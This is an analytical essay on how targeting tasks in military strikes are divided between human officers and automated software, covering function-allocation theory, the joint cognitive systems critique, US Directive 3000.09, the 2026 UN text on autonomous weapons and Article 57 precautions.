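### The work of coordination

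When two parties share a job, they also have to keep each other informed, hand work over and notice when the other is in trouble. Dekker and Woods therefore want designers to ask, "How do we make them get along together?" According to Bradshaw and colleagues, people working with a machine must be able to observe, understand and predict what it does, and redirect it when something goes wrong. Woods calls a machine that works well but lacks these qualities "strong silent automation".

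Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) distinguish hard from soft interdependence in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. In hard interdependence, one party cannot proceed without the other, as when a missile battery waits for an order. Soft interdependence involves help that a party could do without, such as a warning or a progress report. Johnson and colleagues suggest that soft interdependence distinguishes great teams from good ones.

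In the launcher strike, suppose the vehicle drives behind a barn and the software picks up a long vehicle on the other side. The software can keep tracking without reporting the gap, or it can tell the officer that it lost the vehicle for forty seconds and matched it again by shape. The missile can launch without that report, but the officer then has no reason to wonder whether a tanker was parked behind the barn. A list that assigns tracking to the machine doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

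Dividing tasks can also create an authority-responsibility mismatch, in which one party performs a function and another answers for its outcome. Woods observes that when people refer a problem to a human specialist, they generally pass on both the authority to decide and the responsibility for the result. When a program offers solutions, the person remains responsible but in practice can only accept or reject them, which Woods calls a double bind. An officer who rejects a correct label may have to explain why a launcher escaped and fired, while one who accepts every label has given up the decision and still answers for it.

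The officer could escape the bind by forming an independent judgment and comparing it with the program's. Woods notes that this makes the two parties redundant rather than diverse, and leaves open which is more reliable. An independent look at the image would protect against a false label, but it would take the time the software was supposed to save.

### The critique of levels of automation

Johnson and colleagues argue that Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale does not meet these objections, even though it allows people and machines to share a function. They say it mixes the task itself (finding options, choosing and acting) with teamwork (asking, approving and reporting). It also treats the work as a sequence. The veto at level 6 requires the person to watch while the computer works, yet the scale includes no function for stopping.

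Their objection to the order of the levels matters most for targeting. Presenting a few options counts as a low level of automation, but if the person choosing can't see what the machine filtered out, the machine may hold most of the power. Software at level 3 might offer the officer three missiles to choose from and omit the option of waiting until the launcher has left the farm, so that the officer decides only among attacks. Software at a nominally higher level that proposed one missile but displayed everything it had ruled out might leave the officer with more control.

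A machine's level of autonomy also depends on how an analyst defines the task. Johnson and colleagues discuss the robot cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency. Some of the cars could follow a road but could not deal with traffic, so they were fully autonomous at following an empty road but only semi-autonomous at driving the course. Similarly, a patrolling munition is fully autonomous at matching shapes but cannot judge what the launcher is worth to the commander.

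Bradshaw and colleagues replace the single scale with two dimensions. Self-sufficiency is what a machine can do without help, and self-directedness is what people let it do without control. People tend to over-trust a machine with much freedom and little ability, and to underuse one with much ability and little freedom. Early Mars rovers were underused because a large team of engineers controlled them closely to avoid an expensive failure. Even when ability and freedom are balanced, people may not understand what the machine is doing.

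The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion in 2012. Its task force of retired senior officers, technologists and academics unanimously found definitions of levels irrelevant to the real problems, and advised the department to stop debating them. It noted that readers often take the scale to mean that a whole vehicle operates at one level, although the functions in a mission change constantly and each can have its own division of work. Sheridan and Verplank had written about a single decision step. They had also predicted that computers would replace some human functions and place greater demands on others, so much of the criticism concerns how later users interpreted their scale.

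Levels of autonomy remain popular. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes five for software agents and treats autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from capability, which is close to the distinction Bradshaw and colleagues draw. Levels are also useful in orders because they specify whether a missile may launch without approval, but they don't show whether the person approving has the time or information to refuse.

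### Replies to the critique

A headquarters that accepts this argument must still tell a contractor what the software should do. In *Work-focused analysis and design*, Lintern grants that the critics' concerns have merit but warns that their solutions could "cripple our discipline". According to de Winter and Dodou, he also argues that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously give up function allocation. Sheridan similarly complains that nobody has yet worked out what cooperation between humans and machines means in useful terms.

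This reply succeeds against Dekker and Woods's advice to stop asking who does what. Any program does some things and leaves others to people, so a designer who refuses to allocate functions still allocates them, but without deciding to. The school had already nearly admitted the difficulty. *Behind Human Error* opens with a parable in which a man enters the wrong number and a machine blows up. Enlightened people explain that the fault lies with managers and designers. When the managers and designers ask what they should do differently and whether the fixes will be worth the money, the enlightened people are "hesitant in their response".

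Johnson and colleagues give a better answer, claiming that once developers understand who depends on whom, they can decide what to automate and predict the effect of a change. In their example, a computer finds options and waits for a request before choosing one. If the designers let it choose without the request, the person loses a way of directing it and no longer sees the options. This prediction is definite, but a commander can't judge from it whether the loss is worth the seconds gained. For that, the approach needs measurements of speed and accuracy like those behind a Fitts list.

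De Winter and Dodou also object that theories of complementarity are relatively immune to testing, because nobody can compare how well they fit the data. This is true of the broad claim that automation transforms work in complex ways, since almost any result would agree with it. Hoffman and Woods (2005) address a version of the problem in *Toward a Theory of Complex and Cognitive Systems*, where they maintain that their nine principles of human-centred computing are more than tips or cautionary tales. The school's specific claims, however, can be tested. A headquarters that used faster identification to examine each vehicle longer, year after year, would count against the law of stretched systems. Woods's claim that a person and a machine can do worse together than the machine alone is also easy to test.

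The list's defenders are also right that the parts of a system need separate tests. Fitts and colleagues wrote that researchers usually can't measure ultimate goals such as safety directly and need intermediate measures for parts of the system. A test of a classifier needs only a set of labelled images, while a test of a whole headquarters needs an exercise with staff, aircraft and a simulated enemy. The school also needs separate tests, because finding out whether a pair beats its members requires measuring the members. But separate tests can't replace the test of the pair. In the example of the two settings, they would have missed 20 of the 34 wrong vehicles.

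*Function allocation in complex systems* (2013) keeps function allocation but asks designers to decide it for the whole work system, together with the people who commission, sponsor and use that system. This fits the evidence better than abandoning allocation or deciding it task by task. For the launcher software, the planner who estimates harm would be involved before anyone decided how to crop the images.

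*Can't we pretty please retire the phrase functional allocation*, a post on a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society forum, reports that the phrase seems to be coming back with the AI boom. The writer is from Ohio State, where both Fitts and Woods worked, and admits that the university contributed to past acrimony.

### Three predictions that separate the frames

Three assumptions in the literal reading of the Fitts list lead to testable predictions that the joint cognitive systems school disputes.

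The joint cognitive systems school predicts that a team can do worse than the better of the person and the machine working alone, depending on how the two are connected. This should never happen if tasks are independent and each goes to the better performer. Suppose software labels 100 vehicles as launchers or not and gets 90 right. An officer reviews the labels, corrects five of the ten wrong ones and overrules ten of the 90 right ones. The team ends up with 85 correct, five fewer than the software alone. An officer who reviews yes-or-no labels improves on the software only by overruling more wrong labels than right ones. To test the prediction, researchers need results for the person alone, the machine alone and both together on the same cases. Comparing the team only with the unaided officer would miss the loss if the officer alone had got only 80 right.

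The substitution myth is the assumption that a better machine at one step leaves human performance at the other steps unchanged. A better classifier will improve the results of an attack even if people perform exactly as before, so researchers have to measure human performance separately. They could place farm workers in some of the images, have the software leave them unmarked, and count how many the analysts find with the old classifier and with the new one. A Fitts list, read literally, predicts that analysts will find the same share with both. The joint cognitive systems school's general claim is easy to satisfy because it predicts only that the share will change, in either direction. Its law of stretched systems gives a more specific prediction. If the headquarters sets its own pace, analysts with the better classifier should handle more images, spend less time on each and find a smaller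 share of the workers.

**People can recover when the machine fails.** A literal reading of the list makes people the backup, because they improvise better than machines. The school expects this ability to depend on whether the design has kept people informed and in practice. One of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation in 1983, as *The ironies of human factors* (2024) recounts it, is that designers install an automatic system because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it works. Fitts's 1951 group had similar doubts about monitors who must suddenly take over, so Fitts and his critics both disagree with the literal rule on this point.

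Researchers could test the school's claim about recovery by making the classifier fail without warning during an exercise, for instance by having it label every long vehicle a launcher. They would record how long the staff took to notice and how many wrong vehicles they approved in the meantime, then compare the results with those of a staff of equal experience that had never used the software. If the two groups did equally well once the failure began, the claim would be wrong, at least for that design.

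## Lists, doctrine and rules that assign targeting tasks to humans or machines

Lawyers, officers and scholars have been dividing targeting work between people and machines for years, mostly without running tests like those. Their proposals, directives and treaty drafts can't show which division works, but they do show whether the writers see targeting as a set of tasks to hand out or as one system of people and machines. Several writers do both in the same document.

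### Sharkey's list and Cummings's scheme

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, drew up a Fitts list for targeting in *Staying in the Loop* (2016). Most of it repeats the 1951 list. He adds searching and sorting large amounts of data to the machine side, and deliberate reasoning and reasoning about one's own reasoning to the human side.

Sharkey then qualifies the strengths the list assigns to humans, using psychological research that separates quick, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. People thinking automatically cope well with routine, but they suppress doubt, look for confirmation and overlook missing evidence. So an officer has the strengths on the list only when there is time and information to deliberate. Sharkey therefore grades five ways of supervising a weapon by how much deliberation they allow.

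| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates, including about whether any of them is a lawful target |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable, because it invites automation bias |
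| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

The same officer, with the same strengths, has the final word at levels 2 and 3, so a list of strengths can't explain why Sharkey accepts level 2 and rejects level 3. His reason is that a single recommendation affects the officer's thinking differently from a choice between several options. This is a claim about how the officer and the software work together, and experiments could refute it. Johnson and colleagues' objection that the software decides which options the person sees also applies to level 2.

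Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies human-machine systems, sorts tasks by the kind of thinking they require. Her 2014 article adds expertise to the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's three categories of skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behavior. Skill-based work is practiced and nearly automatic, like holding an aircraft level. Rule-based work follows a known procedure. In knowledge-based work, no procedure fully fits, so people must reason from their understanding of the situation. Expertise is judgment, built on long experience, in the most uncertain cases. Cummings considers skill-based work a good candidate for automation if the sensors are reliable, and rule-based work a possible one if the rules are well tested. She wants people in charge of the other two kinds, with software helping to organize the data.

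In the launcher strike, steering the missile would be skill-based, and checking the aim point against the no-strike list would be rule-based. Working out whether an odd shape is a disguised launcher would be knowledge-based, and weighing the launcher against the farm would need expertise.

Her criterion, uncertainty, has an advantage over a fixed list because it varies with circumstances. Matching a vehicle to a stored profile is close to rule-based work while the enemy parks launchers in the open, but it becomes a knowledge-based problem once the enemy covers them with tarpaulins. If a headquarters had assigned the matching to software before the campaign, somebody would need to notice the change and return the task to a person. That depends on what the software shows people, so the scheme stays accurate only if its users also ask the joint cognitive systems school's questions.

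### Human command with shared control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) divides the work by kind of authority. Many states and campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control" over weapons, a phrase with no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues think it presupposes a machine with little autonomy and a person who manages it closely. They expect people to move from control to command as robots become more autonomous, and they propose meaningful human command as the standard.

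They take the distinction between command and control from Australian military doctrine. Command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinates do, and concerns how they carry out orders. Their model is mission command, which NATO has adopted as its command philosophy. The commander states the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. If the subordinates are machines, a commander might order a group of munitions to keep launchers from leaving the forest before dawn and to stay away from the farm. The munitions would choose the search pattern and which of them attacks.

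Under this division, a commander keeps accountability because a machine can't bear it, however well the machine plans. Better software therefore doesn't reduce the human share, whereas it does under a Fitts list, which assigns each task to whichever performs it better.

Mission command is hard to apply to machines because it was designed for human subordinates. It relies on mutual trust, a shared understanding of the problem and a duty to use initiative. A lieutenant sent to stop launchers would probably hold fire on finding refugees asleep under a launcher's trailer, but a munition would do so only if its designers had provided for a similar situation. Hepworth and colleagues assess whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, and for several of them they answer "Yes and No", depending on the context. If the machine can't meet a principle, there is an authority-responsibility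 mismatch, because the commander is accountable for execution that nobody who understands the intent is carrying out.

### Directive 3000.09

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) sets US policy. It replaced a 2012 directive and, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, kept the earlier definition of an autonomous weapon system, whose key words are "select and engage". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The department also recognizes an intermediate class, operator-supervised weapons, which can act alone while a person watches and can step in.

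Like a list, these definitions break an attack into functions and classify the weapon by who performs one of them. The directive's main requirement, by contrast, is that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that the phrase has no formal definition, and that US diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate because the right level changes with the environment. The phrase doesn't require constant control. People could exercise this judgment when they limit the munition's area and time, or when they watch it attack.

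The department also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This rule resembles what Bradshaw and his colleagues recommend. The directive therefore defines weapons by tasks and regulates them partly as joint systems, but it doesn't define "appropriate" in a way that testers can measure.

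In 2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The revision was still pending in late July.

### The UN text of September 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and much of the argument has been about verbs. In September 2025 the draft before their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* described a dispute over the word "identify". By December the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) included "identify", "select" and "engage". Each verb added to a definition with "and" can narrow it. If a weapon must do all three things to count, one that chooses among vehicles people have already identified might not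 be covered.

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report by consensus. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, examines its wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The report describes an autonomous weapon as a set of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with fatal results, without its operator stepping in. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. Sari thinks the new phrase reaches further. In a network, one sensor may find a vehicle, a distant program may check it and a munition may attack it, and these roles may change from one attack to the next. Even software that might contribute to such an attack could then count as part of a weapon and need a legal review.

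This unit is larger than a single weapon, which brings the text nearer to the joint cognitive systems school, but it includes only machines. The operator appears in the characterization as the person who doesn't intervene, whereas Hollnagel and Woods would have put that person inside the system.

According to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explained that the characterization depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Just Security applies the US terms differently. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Just Security treats it as semi-autonomous in practice because the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide on each engagement. Under the UN wording, the same drone might count as autonomous.

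Another part of the report requires control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with the law. States disputed the order of those words, according to a South Korean campaigner's account, OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*. The draft had put judgment first. Egypt objected that if control came first, a state could consider the requirement met once it had fitted a safety device to the machine. The United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea favored putting control first, and that order stayed. Ireland and Norway secured an added sentence saying that, however control works, people must judge which measures the law requires and put those measures into practice.

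Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) complains that Russia and the United States weakened the text, and that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability disappeared. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but the loss also matters to the comparison of the two frames because the joint systems school holds that people must be able to predict and understand a machine to work with it. Part of the idea survived. The chair told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the report's measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons can be understood. Still, understanding a weapon's likely effects before launch is less than being able to follow what it is doing.

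States also disagree about what the agreed wording requires of them. Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. The review conference in November 2026 gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately.

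### Whether selecting and engaging are separate tasks

The US and UN definitions both work only if "select" and "engage" are tasks that are each done by either a person or a machine. This is true for a single known target. If an officer picks out one vehicle on a screen and a missile homes in on it, the officer has selected the target and the missile has engaged it.

It works less well for groups. In a Just Security example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks seen twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether the operator or the swarm selected them. The UN experts faced the same problem with their text, which does not count a weapon as autonomous if it attacks only a "specific group of targets" chosen by people. Pakistan, the ICRC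 and several others wanted "group of specific targets" because they feared that anyone who matched a profile, such as a person in khaki carrying something long, could count as a member of a specific group. Their wording was not adopted, but the chair partly addressed their concern by recording an understanding that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people name only a class of objects and the system decides which of them to attack. The scattered tanks fall somewhere between a specific group and a class.

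Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, concludes that the problem lies in the verb "select". To select is to choose among alternatives, and in NATO doctrine staffs do this in stages, applying one criterion after another to a pool of candidates until a few remain. An operator who tells a munition to look for launchers on a forest road has already made much of the selection, and the munition completes it by matching a vehicle to the profile. Even in a truly autonomous weapon, neither identification nor selection is fully automated. Sari would spend less effort on the words that join the verbs and more on how the operator and the system share the work. This approach is still function allocation, but it divides the work into smaller tasks than "select".

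Ekelhof had made a related argument in 2018 from her observation of NATO practice. The alliance's governing council approves broad sets of targets before the targeting cycle begins, and staffs consider selection again in several later phases. People therefore exercise control throughout the process, and much of that control has no direct connection to a weapon. She wants the debate to move from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting. In her view, new technology changes what people do and doesn't simply replace them. It might increase their control by improving their understanding of the situation, or it might cause an unacceptable loss of control if armed forces introduce it carelessly.

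Her account is another reason to distrust a rule that reserves only the last step for a person. But it can also make control look more secure than it is. In the launcher strike, the council has approved attacks on the missile force, analysts have marked the road and the commander has set the priority, but none of them knows about the two people on the tractor. Many people can each control part of an attack while nobody controls the strike that is about to happen. Ekelhof's process shows where to look for control, but another standard must determine how much is enough at the last step.

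### The MABA-MABA trap

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, describes a mistake that lawmakers make with such standards and calls it the MABA-MABA trap. Lawmakers worry that an algorithm is rigid, biased or helpless in unusual cases, so they require a person in the decision because people are flexible and have judgment. They don't check whether the person can use those strengths in that position, or what new faults the combination of human and algorithm has.

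They advise lawmakers to regulate the whole human-in-the-loop system and to begin by deciding what the person is for. A person might be there to correct errors, take over when the machine fails, justify the decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, slow the process down or bear the blame. These jobs call for different designs. An officer who is supposed to correct the machine's labels needs a second image and time to study it. One who is there to slow the process down needs the authority to delay a strike even if the launcher escapes. One who is there to bear the blame only needs to be identified in the record. All of these designs would satisfy a rule that "a human must approve each strike."

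The argument shows that good reasons for wanting a human are not enough to establish that adding one improves decisions. It doesn't show that adding one usually makes them worse, which would have to be measured. A government that removes the officer because a classifier scored well on tests has likewise not checked how the change affects decisions.

The texts above avoid the trap to different degrees. Sharkey rejects his level 3, which very nearly describes it. The Pentagon's interface rule is meant to equip the person for the job. A state that relied only on the UN requirement of control and human judgment could fall into the trap, but the sentence that Ireland and Norway obtained makes that harder to defend because it requires measures to work in practice.

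### What Article 57 assumes

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which sets out the duty of precaution, is older than any of these texts. It places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The article assigns these duties by role, without comparing human and machine abilities, so people would still hold them if software became better at every step.

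The article also does not reserve particular tasks for them. Commanders have never had to look through the camera themselves, and rely on analysts, sensors and reports. Sari breaks verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging whether the law permits an attack on that kind of object, and establishing which actual object is the target. He then maps how operators and machines share these elements in two types of weapon. The ICRC takes the stricter position that nobody may ever delegate a legal assessment to a machine.

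They also differ about when verification should happen. On Sari's reading, the ICRC suggests that an operator must complete it before launching an autonomous weapon. Sari argues that this can't be done in full, because the duty concerns the actual object under attack, and nobody knows which object that is until the weapon has found it. Suppose an operator activates the patrolling munition at ten o'clock, having checked that only launchers use the road and that five people live at the farm. At twenty past eleven it matches a vehicle that has stopped beside a school bus. The operator checked the road but hasn't verified this vehicle. The estimate of civilian harm is also inadequate, since planners can't weigh the harm from attacking a target they haven't yet verified.

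This doesn't make every such weapon unlawful. Navies have used automatic guns on ships to shoot down incoming missiles since the 1980s, and that use leaves little to verify at the last moment. On a road with farm traffic, much more of the duty to verify falls at the last moment, so the lawful division of work depends on where the weapon is used as well as on what the machine can do.

The word "feasible" is a reason to assess the officer and the software together. States commonly take it to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a trial on a thousand vehicles the software alone would attack twelve wrong ones. With an officer who approves its labels from a cropped image, the number rises to fifteen, and with an officer who also sees a second image, it falls to four. Testing the officer and the software separately would not reveal these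 differences. If the second image is practical to provide, a commander who does without it would have a hard time claiming to have done everything feasible, and having an officer approve the labels would not excuse the omission.

Article 57 also requires that an unlawful attack be cancelled or suspended, but it does not specify who must do this. In the launcher strike, the drone's camera may show the tractor, the crew may hold the abort switch, and only the officer may know that the farm has seasonal workers. All three could perform their assigned tasks correctly and the missile would still land, unless someone had arranged to bring the picture, the officer's knowledge and the switch together in time.

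## Formal analyses of who does what in an attack

Designers can work out before anyone builds the software whether the drone's picture, the officer's knowledge and the abort switch will be available together in time to stop an attack. Most function allocation methods give them little help with this. According to *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, most methods mainly compare the capabilities of humans and automation, then consider secondary factors such as cost, regulations and workers' health and safety. Some engineers have developed methods that also cover the connections between tasks, and a few have applied them to weapons.

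### Five requirements and eight measures

Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, distinguish taskwork, such as identifying the launcher, from teamwork, such as telling the crew that the identification has changed. Each way of dividing the taskwork creates its own teamwork. The two aerospace engineers reviewed the problems that earlier researchers had found and derived five requirements for any allocation:

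1. Each agent, human or machine, can perform each function it receives.
2. Each agent can perform all its functions together under realistic conditions.
3. The team can manage the teamwork that the allocation creates.
4. The allocation suits the way the work changes over time.
5. Designers choose the allocation deliberately and early.

A Fitts list helps only with the requirement that each agent can perform each of its functions. An allocation can meet that requirement and still overload someone. In the launcher strike, an officer may be able to check a label, answer the aircraft and reread the estimate of harm to the farm, but not all within the same forty seconds. Feigh and Pritchett say that automation generally lowers people's average workload but often produces sudden peaks, especially in emergencies, so a designer who calculates only the average will miss the peaks.

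Their example for changes over time is a cockpit in which the pilot controls the aircraft's pitch by hand while the autothrottle controls its speed. Pitch and speed affect each other, so when the autothrottle changes the speed, the pilot has to correct the pitch. Each keeps disturbing the other's work, even though a list would show their tasks as separate. Something similar could happen if one program steered the drone towards new targets while an officer relied on the same drone to watch the road until the missile landed.

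The requirement of deliberate choice is meant to counter the habit of leaving people whatever the machine doesn't do, which Woods had criticized in expert systems. Robert Bailey called this habit "leftover allocation" in 1982.

Feigh and Pritchett don't claim that any allocation is best for every operation. A designer can use their requirements to reject an allocation, but needs another way to compare two acceptable ones. Pritchett and colleagues (2014) developed measures of eight issues for such comparisons in *Measuring human-automation function allocation*. The right-hand column below lists what testers might record for each issue in an exercise with launcher software.

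| Issue | What testers might record |
|---|---|
| Workload | How much the officer has to do in each five-minute period |
| Stability of the work environment | How far ahead the officer can tell what will need attention next |
| Mismatches between responsibility and authority | How many functions the software performs while the officer answers for the results |
| Incoherent allocations | How many single judgments the officer and the software split between them |
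| Interruptive automation | How often an alert breaks into another task |
| The automation's boundary conditions | How often the software works in conditions its designers did not plan for, such as snow |
| Limits on human adaptation | Whether the officer can change the order of the steps when time is short |
| Mission performance | Launchers hit, wrong vehicles hit and time taken |

Pritchett and her colleagues demonstrated the measures on simulations of an airliner's flight deck during descent, comparing several ways of dividing the work between the crew and the automatic systems. They warn that improving one measure may worsen another. For example, software that gives fewer alerts interrupts the officer less, but the officer may learn too late that the vehicle has moved.

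A defender of the Fitts list could reply that only mission performance matters. The other seven measures would then be useful only if they predicted it, and a simulated descent can't show that they do so for an attack. But in war, staffs often don't learn for weeks whether they hit the right vehicle, while testers can record interruptions and workload in any exercise. Mismatches between responsibility and authority also matter for their own sake if the law requires somebody to answer for an attack.

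In 2016 two engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga, recommended the five requirements and eight measures to the diplomats discussing autonomous weapons at the UN. They pointed out that the requirements concern performance and don't specify whether a person must take part. An allocation that upheld the laws of war could meet them with a person in every step or in none, so people who favor a ban and people who favor regulation could use the same method. Canellas and Haga knew of no computer simulation of people working with autonomous weapons, so they suggested starting with simpler models that don't change over time, such as a list of functions showing which agent performs each one.

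### Two standards of control and three classes of weapon

Canellas and Haga (2015) had already applied such a list to the law in *Toward meaningful human control of autonomous weapons systems through function allocation*. The paper sets out who does what in the three US classes of weapon (semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous) and under two proposed standards of meaningful human control. The standards came from two groups that want to ban fully autonomous weapons: Article 36, a British non-governmental organization, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Article 36 required an operator with "adequate contextual information" and "a positive action" by that operator to start an attack. ICRAC asked for more, including "full contextual and situational awareness" and "active cognitive participation in the attack".

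Canellas and Haga concluded that weapons in all three US classes would be illegal if either standard became law, solely because both standards require a person to control the engagement of targets, whereas the US definitions give that function to the weapon.

This result is startling because the semi-autonomous class includes missiles that home in on a target after an operator has picked it out and fired. The result depends on "engage" having the same meaning in the US definitions and in the two standards. In the US definitions the missile engages the target, so the verb covers what happens after launch. The group Article 36 meant something broader by control. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, quotes the group as saying that control concerns when, where and how people use weapons, whom or what they use them against,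 and the effects. An officer who fires a homing missile at one chosen vehicle controls most of these things without steering the missile.

Splitting engagement into smaller functions makes the difference easier to see.

| Function | Missile fired at one chosen vehicle (semi-autonomous) | Ship's gun in automatic mode (operator-supervised) | Munition patrolling the forest road (autonomous) |
|---|---|---|---|
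| Deciding to attack this object | Officer | Gun, unless the operator objects | Munition, within limits the operator set |
| Starting the attack | Officer | Gun | Operator at launch, or munition when it dives |
| Steering towards the object | Missile | Gun | Munition |
| Stopping the attack | Officer, if there is a data link | Operator | Possibly nobody |

If engaging means steering, all three weapons fail both standards, and so does every homing missile. If it means deciding to attack a particular object, the missile passes, the patrolling munition fails, and the ship's gun passes only if a chance to object counts as control. A state could also argue that the operator starts the attack by launching the munition, in which case even the autonomous weapon would meet Article 36's requirement of "positive action". The finding that all three classes would be illegal is correct only on the narrowest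 reading of "engage".

The list was still useful because it led Canellas and Haga to the verb the legal result depends on, but it wrongly presented engagement as one function. In 2016 they acknowledged that proposals for meaningful human control would outlaw many weapons that armed forces already use without controversy, which they took as a sign that the proposals lacked technical detail.

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) starts from weapons in use and identifies three components of meaningful control. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful, and designers, testers and trainers have made effective control possible. None of these requires a person to steer the weapon, so a homing missile can be under meaningful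 human control. The components describe the operator, the weapon and the training together, much as the joint cognitive systems school would. They don't specify how much information is enough.

### An officer who approves a machine's nomination

In an airliner, the crew are responsible for the safety of the flight, while the autopilot has authority over important parts of flying the aircraft. Engineers can count such mismatches between authority and responsibility by going through a list of functions.

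Suppose software finds a vehicle in the forest, labels it a launcher and ranks it first, and an officer approves the nomination. The officer has authority only over the approval. If the vehicle turns out to be a tanker, the officer will probably have to answer for the strike, although the mistake happened in the labelling. The list of functions therefore has three mismatches between authority and responsibility, in finding, labelling and ranking.

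An officer who is responsible for the label also has to check it, a function that doesn't appear on the list. Checking takes time, images and attention that nobody allocated. Feigh and Pritchett warn that people may do this extra monitoring less thoroughly than the design requires, because other tasks compete for their attention or they become complacent. A designer could find the problem by adding "check the label" to the officer's functions and asking again whether one person can perform them all.

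To reduce the mismatch, the software could withhold its label until the officer has identified the vehicle. The officer would then share authority over the identification, but each vehicle would take perhaps a minute longer. Alternatively, the organization could shift some of the responsibility to the commander who chose to use the software at a particular setting. The commander could answer for its known error rate, and the officer only for errors that were visible on the screen. Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025), in *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, propose that analysts mark responsibility points and decision points, where an agent has a choice of action, along with the functions. In the launcher strike, the choice of the software's setting would be a decision point that a list of functions could easily omit, because someone made that choice weeks earlier.

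The number of mismatches is lowest when people do everything, because a machine can't bear responsibility and so every function it performs adds a mismatch. Steering the missile counts for as much as labelling the vehicle, though hardly anyone would want an officer to steer by hand. It would be more useful to count only the functions whose failure the responsible person could not notice in time. Staffs made up entirely of people have a similar problem, because the officer also answers for strikes that rest on an analyst's work. But the analyst usually knows that he or she can be questioned and disciplined too.

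### Interdependence analysis

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turns the idea of interdependence into a procedure. The designer breaks the work into tasks and lists what each one requires, such as knowledge, a sensor or the ability to act. For each task, the designer then names a performer and possible supporters and gives each a color. For the performer, green means able to do the task alone, yellow means not fully reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means no ability. For a supporter, orange means the performer can't do the task without the help, yellow means the help makes the result more reliable, green means the help makes the work more efficient, and red means the supporter can't help. The designer repeats this with a different performer to find other ways to divide the work.

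The colors show where the parties could depend on each other, and the designer decides which of these relationships to support. Each relationship needs the qualities that Bradshaw and colleagues ask of machines, but in both directions, so each party must be able to observe, predict and direct the other.

| Step | Who can do it | Who can help | What they must see | What they must predict | What they must be able to direct |
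|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the vehicle (fix) | Software, not fully reliably | An analyst can catch decoys and tankers | Which features the label rests on | Which vehicles the software tends to confuse | The analyst can change the label or send for a second image |
| Follow it past the barn (track) | Software, unreliably when something blocks the view | An analyst can compare the vehicle before and after the gap | That the track broke, and for how long | Where on the road it will probably break again | The analyst can restart the track or move another sensor |
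| Break off the strike (engage) | The crew, who hold the abort switch but can't see the road | Drone software can spot the tractor, and the officer knows about the farm workers | The road, and the time to impact | The last moment at which an abort will work | The officer can order an abort, and the software can warn the crew directly |

In the first two rows the software is yellow as performer and the analyst is yellow as supporter, so the strike could go ahead without the analyst but would be less reliable. In the last row the crew are orange because they have the switch but depend on the drone or the officer to know when to use it. A Fitts list would have assigned the abort to the crew without showing that dependence.

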